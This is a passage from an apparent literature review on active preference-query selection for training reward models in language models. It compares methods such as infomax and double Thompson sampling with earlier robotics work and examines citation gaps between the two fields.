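p̄(1 − p̄) − average of p(1 − p) = average of p² − p̄².

The right-hand side is the variance of p. Infomax is therefore information gain with a different measure of uncertainty.

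| | Information gain in robotics | Infomax for language models |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Weights on a few chosen features | The reward computed by a neural network |
| How the program represents uncertainty | Weight vectors sampled from a belief | 30 draws from an ensemble of ten networks |
| Chance of each answer | Logistic function of the reward difference | The same |
| Uncertainty about the answer | H(p̄) | p̄(1 − p̄) |
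| Expected difficulty of answering | Average of H(p) | Average of p(1 − p) |
| Candidate questions | Pairs of trajectories | Pairs of responses to one random prompt |
| Cost of asking | Optional penalty, which also tells the program when to stop | None |

The entry for the chance of each answer is based on the assumption that one formula contains an error. As printed, the infomax algorithm divides one reward by the sum of the two, which is zero when the rewards are 1 and −1. The loss used to train the reward model takes exponentials of the rewards, so the algorithm almost certainly should too.

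Infomax is also related to volume removal through its first term, p̄(1 − p̄). With two options, volume removal maximizes twice this term. Infomax subtracts the expected difficulty from it, which is the same correction that Bıyık and colleagues made in 2019.

Information gain and infomax can still rank questions differently. Suppose two equally plausible reward functions put the probability that the first response is preferred at 0.4 and 0.6 for one pair of responses, and at 0.02 and 0.22 for another. The variance is 0.01 for both pairs, so infomax ranks them equally. The information gain is 0.029 bits for the first pair and 0.079 bits for the second. The second gain is larger because the unlikely answer is eleven times as likely under one reward function as under the other, so seeing it would strongly favour that function.

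Christiano and colleagues' 2017 rule is an even closer match to infomax, because it also ranked pairs by the variance of the predicted preference. Gleave and Irving tried the same kind of rule on text in 2022. These two papers on neural reward models are therefore the most direct precedents for infomax, but Dwaracherla and colleagues cite neither.

The robotics precedent is weaker for double Thompson sampling, because the robotics rules aimed to learn the reward weights rather than find the best option. Dwaracherla and colleagues take the method from a 2016 paper on dueling bandits by Wu and Liu, which they cite when they introduce it.

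### The ancestries that the papers claim

Dwaracherla and colleagues place their paper in a long line of research on exploration. They describe their problem as a contextual dueling bandit and trace Thompson sampling back to William Thompson's 1933 paper. Benjamin Van Roy, one of the four authors, is also an author of ten of the paper's 40 references, including work on epistemic neural networks, ensemble sampling and information-directed sampling. The group therefore already had its own methods for measuring uncertainty and choosing informative actions.

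Mehta and colleagues combine ideas from three earlier papers. Char and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that chooses which contexts to practise on before it is deployed. Li and colleagues (2023) supplied the rule of picking the context where the value of the best action is most uncertain. Xu and colleagues (2020) used the Borda function, an option's chance of beating a random alternative, to turn comparisons into an ordinary optimization problem. Mehta and colleagues extended this function to many contexts.

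Muldrew and colleagues build on pool-based active learning, in which a program selects examples from a fixed collection of unlabelled data. They restart training from the original weights after every round, following a 2017 study of Bayesian active learning for images. For their entropy score, they cite earlier evidence that the entropy of a language model's predictions is a well-calibrated measure of its uncertainty.

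Coste and colleagues draw their penalties from other sources. They cite optimization textbooks for taking the mean or the minimum of several estimates, and research on imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning for subtracting the variance. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of past experience and can overestimate the value of actions that its data do not cover, much as a policy can exploit a reward model on unfamiliar responses. Robotics work on choosing questions is less relevant here because their method does not choose any.

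Yang and colleagues draw mainly on Bayesian deep learning, adapting a method that some of them had developed to estimate uncertainty in fine-tuned language models. Scheid and colleagues rely on optimal design, which is more than half a century older than the driving experiments.

Ji and colleagues trace learning from human preferences to two 2017 papers, by Wirth and colleagues and by Christiano and colleagues. Their discussion of related work then covers dueling bandits and active learning but doesn't mention the robotics work on preference queries. They cite selective sampling as a precedent, in which examples arrive one at a time and the program decides whether to request each label. Their APPO algorithm similarly decides whether to request a label for each comparison.

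Ji and colleagues describe research from 2018 onwards that penalizes an agent for each reward it observes, much like the optional penalty per question in Bıyık and colleagues' robotics work. Ji and colleagues instead measure regret and the number of queries separately.

Accounts of which work a paper builds on can conflict. Mehta and colleagues write that Ji and colleagues' paper builds on their own active contextual dueling bandit setting. But Ji and colleagues attribute the setting to the dueling-bandit literature, and say that among studies of regret in dueling bandits, only a 2023 paper by Sekhari and colleagues had considered the number of queries. The citations don't show whether the two groups reached similar formulations independently or the earlier paper influenced the later one without acknowledgment.

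### Surveys that connect the fields

Some surveys, such as Kaufmann and colleagues' *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cover both control tasks and language models. That survey discusses query selection as a general problem, and one of its criteria for choosing queries, ease of answering, was central to Bıyık and colleagues' earlier robotics work.

A researcher could also get from the bandit papers to the robotics papers by following a small group of authors. Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier, who helped write the survey, both co-wrote the survey of dueling bandits that Mehta and colleagues cite. Hüllermeier also co-wrote a 2012 paper on preference-based reinforcement learning in the same reference list.

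None of the four papers cites the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, which appeared in 2023, perhaps too late for some of them. A survey can make older work easier to find, but authors who learn about a method from the survey may cite only the survey, which gives the original researchers no visible credit.

### What a missing citation can mean

The omissions could reflect neglect, independent work or a shared source. For infomax, the evidence for a shared source is good, because Dwaracherla and colleagues cite David MacKay's 1992 paper, which used the same criterion as Bıyık and colleagues. Researchers who started from MacKay's work could reach a similar rule without reading any robotics research.

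It is also plausible that the Van Roy group worked independently, given its long record in exploration. But that doesn't fully explain the missing references, because the group knew of at least one paper by Sadigh and Dragan, and earlier work on preference queries would be just as relevant to readers either way.

How preference training reached language models may explain part of the gap. Dwaracherla et al. and Muldrew et al. both cite the InstructGPT paper and Stiennon et al.'s work on summaries, and Christiano co-wrote both cited papers. A researcher who learned about preference training from those papers would have seen no active selection there and could easily have treated it as a new addition.

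Recent papers also fail to cite one another, so the gaps are not limited to robotics. Mehta and colleagues describe seven concurrent papers on selecting data for language models in an appendix, but they do not cite Dwaracherla and colleagues, who worked on the same problem and do not cite them either. The field was growing quickly, and authors may have missed closely related work wherever it came from.

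A citation is equally weak evidence of influence. Coste and colleagues cite PEBBLE, but nothing in their method depends on it. Mehta and colleagues cite Akrour, but their algorithm would look much the same without that reference. A borrowed formula, a reused experiment or an explicit statement that an earlier result prompted a design choice would be stronger evidence. The four papers contain such evidence of influence from research on bandits, Bayesian active learning and offline reinforcement learning, but not from robotics.

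Some of the uncited work could have been useful. Mehta and colleagues score a large batch of prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones, and Muldrew and colleagues select their pairs in a similar way. Neither method prevents a batch from containing many similar questions. Bıyık and Sadigh described this problem in 2018 and tested several remedies. Muldrew and colleagues suggest measuring diversity within a batch as future work, but they cite BatchBALD, a 2019 method from another field, Bayesian active learning.

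Earlier negative results were more directly relevant. Christiano and colleagues' ablation and Gleave and Irving's tests on text had both given reason to doubt selection by ensemble variance. Dwaracherla and colleagues say their results are the first, to their knowledge, to show substantial benefits from active exploration in tuning language models. The earlier failures are consistent with that claim, but a reader who knew about them would have had more reason to ask whether active selection worked this time because of the acquisition rule, the uncertainty estimates or the simulated rater.
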